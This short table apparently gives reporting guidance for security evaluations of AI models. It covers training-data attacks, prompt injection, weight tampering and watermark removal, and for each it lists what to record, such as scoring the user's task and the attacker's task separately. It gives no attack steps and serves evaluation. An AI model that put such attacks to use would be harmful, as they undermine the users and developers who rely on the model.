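| Training-data attacks | What counts as one item, how non-members were chosen, a blind baseline | Separate leakage from a flawed test |
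| Prompt injection | The user's task and the attacker's task, scored separately | Tell resistance from incompetence |
| Altered weights | Training data, steps, settings tried, and ability after the attack | Judge the cost and value of the altered model |
| Watermark removal | Detector threshold, false positive rate, and quality of the same altered items | Know whether removal ruined the output |
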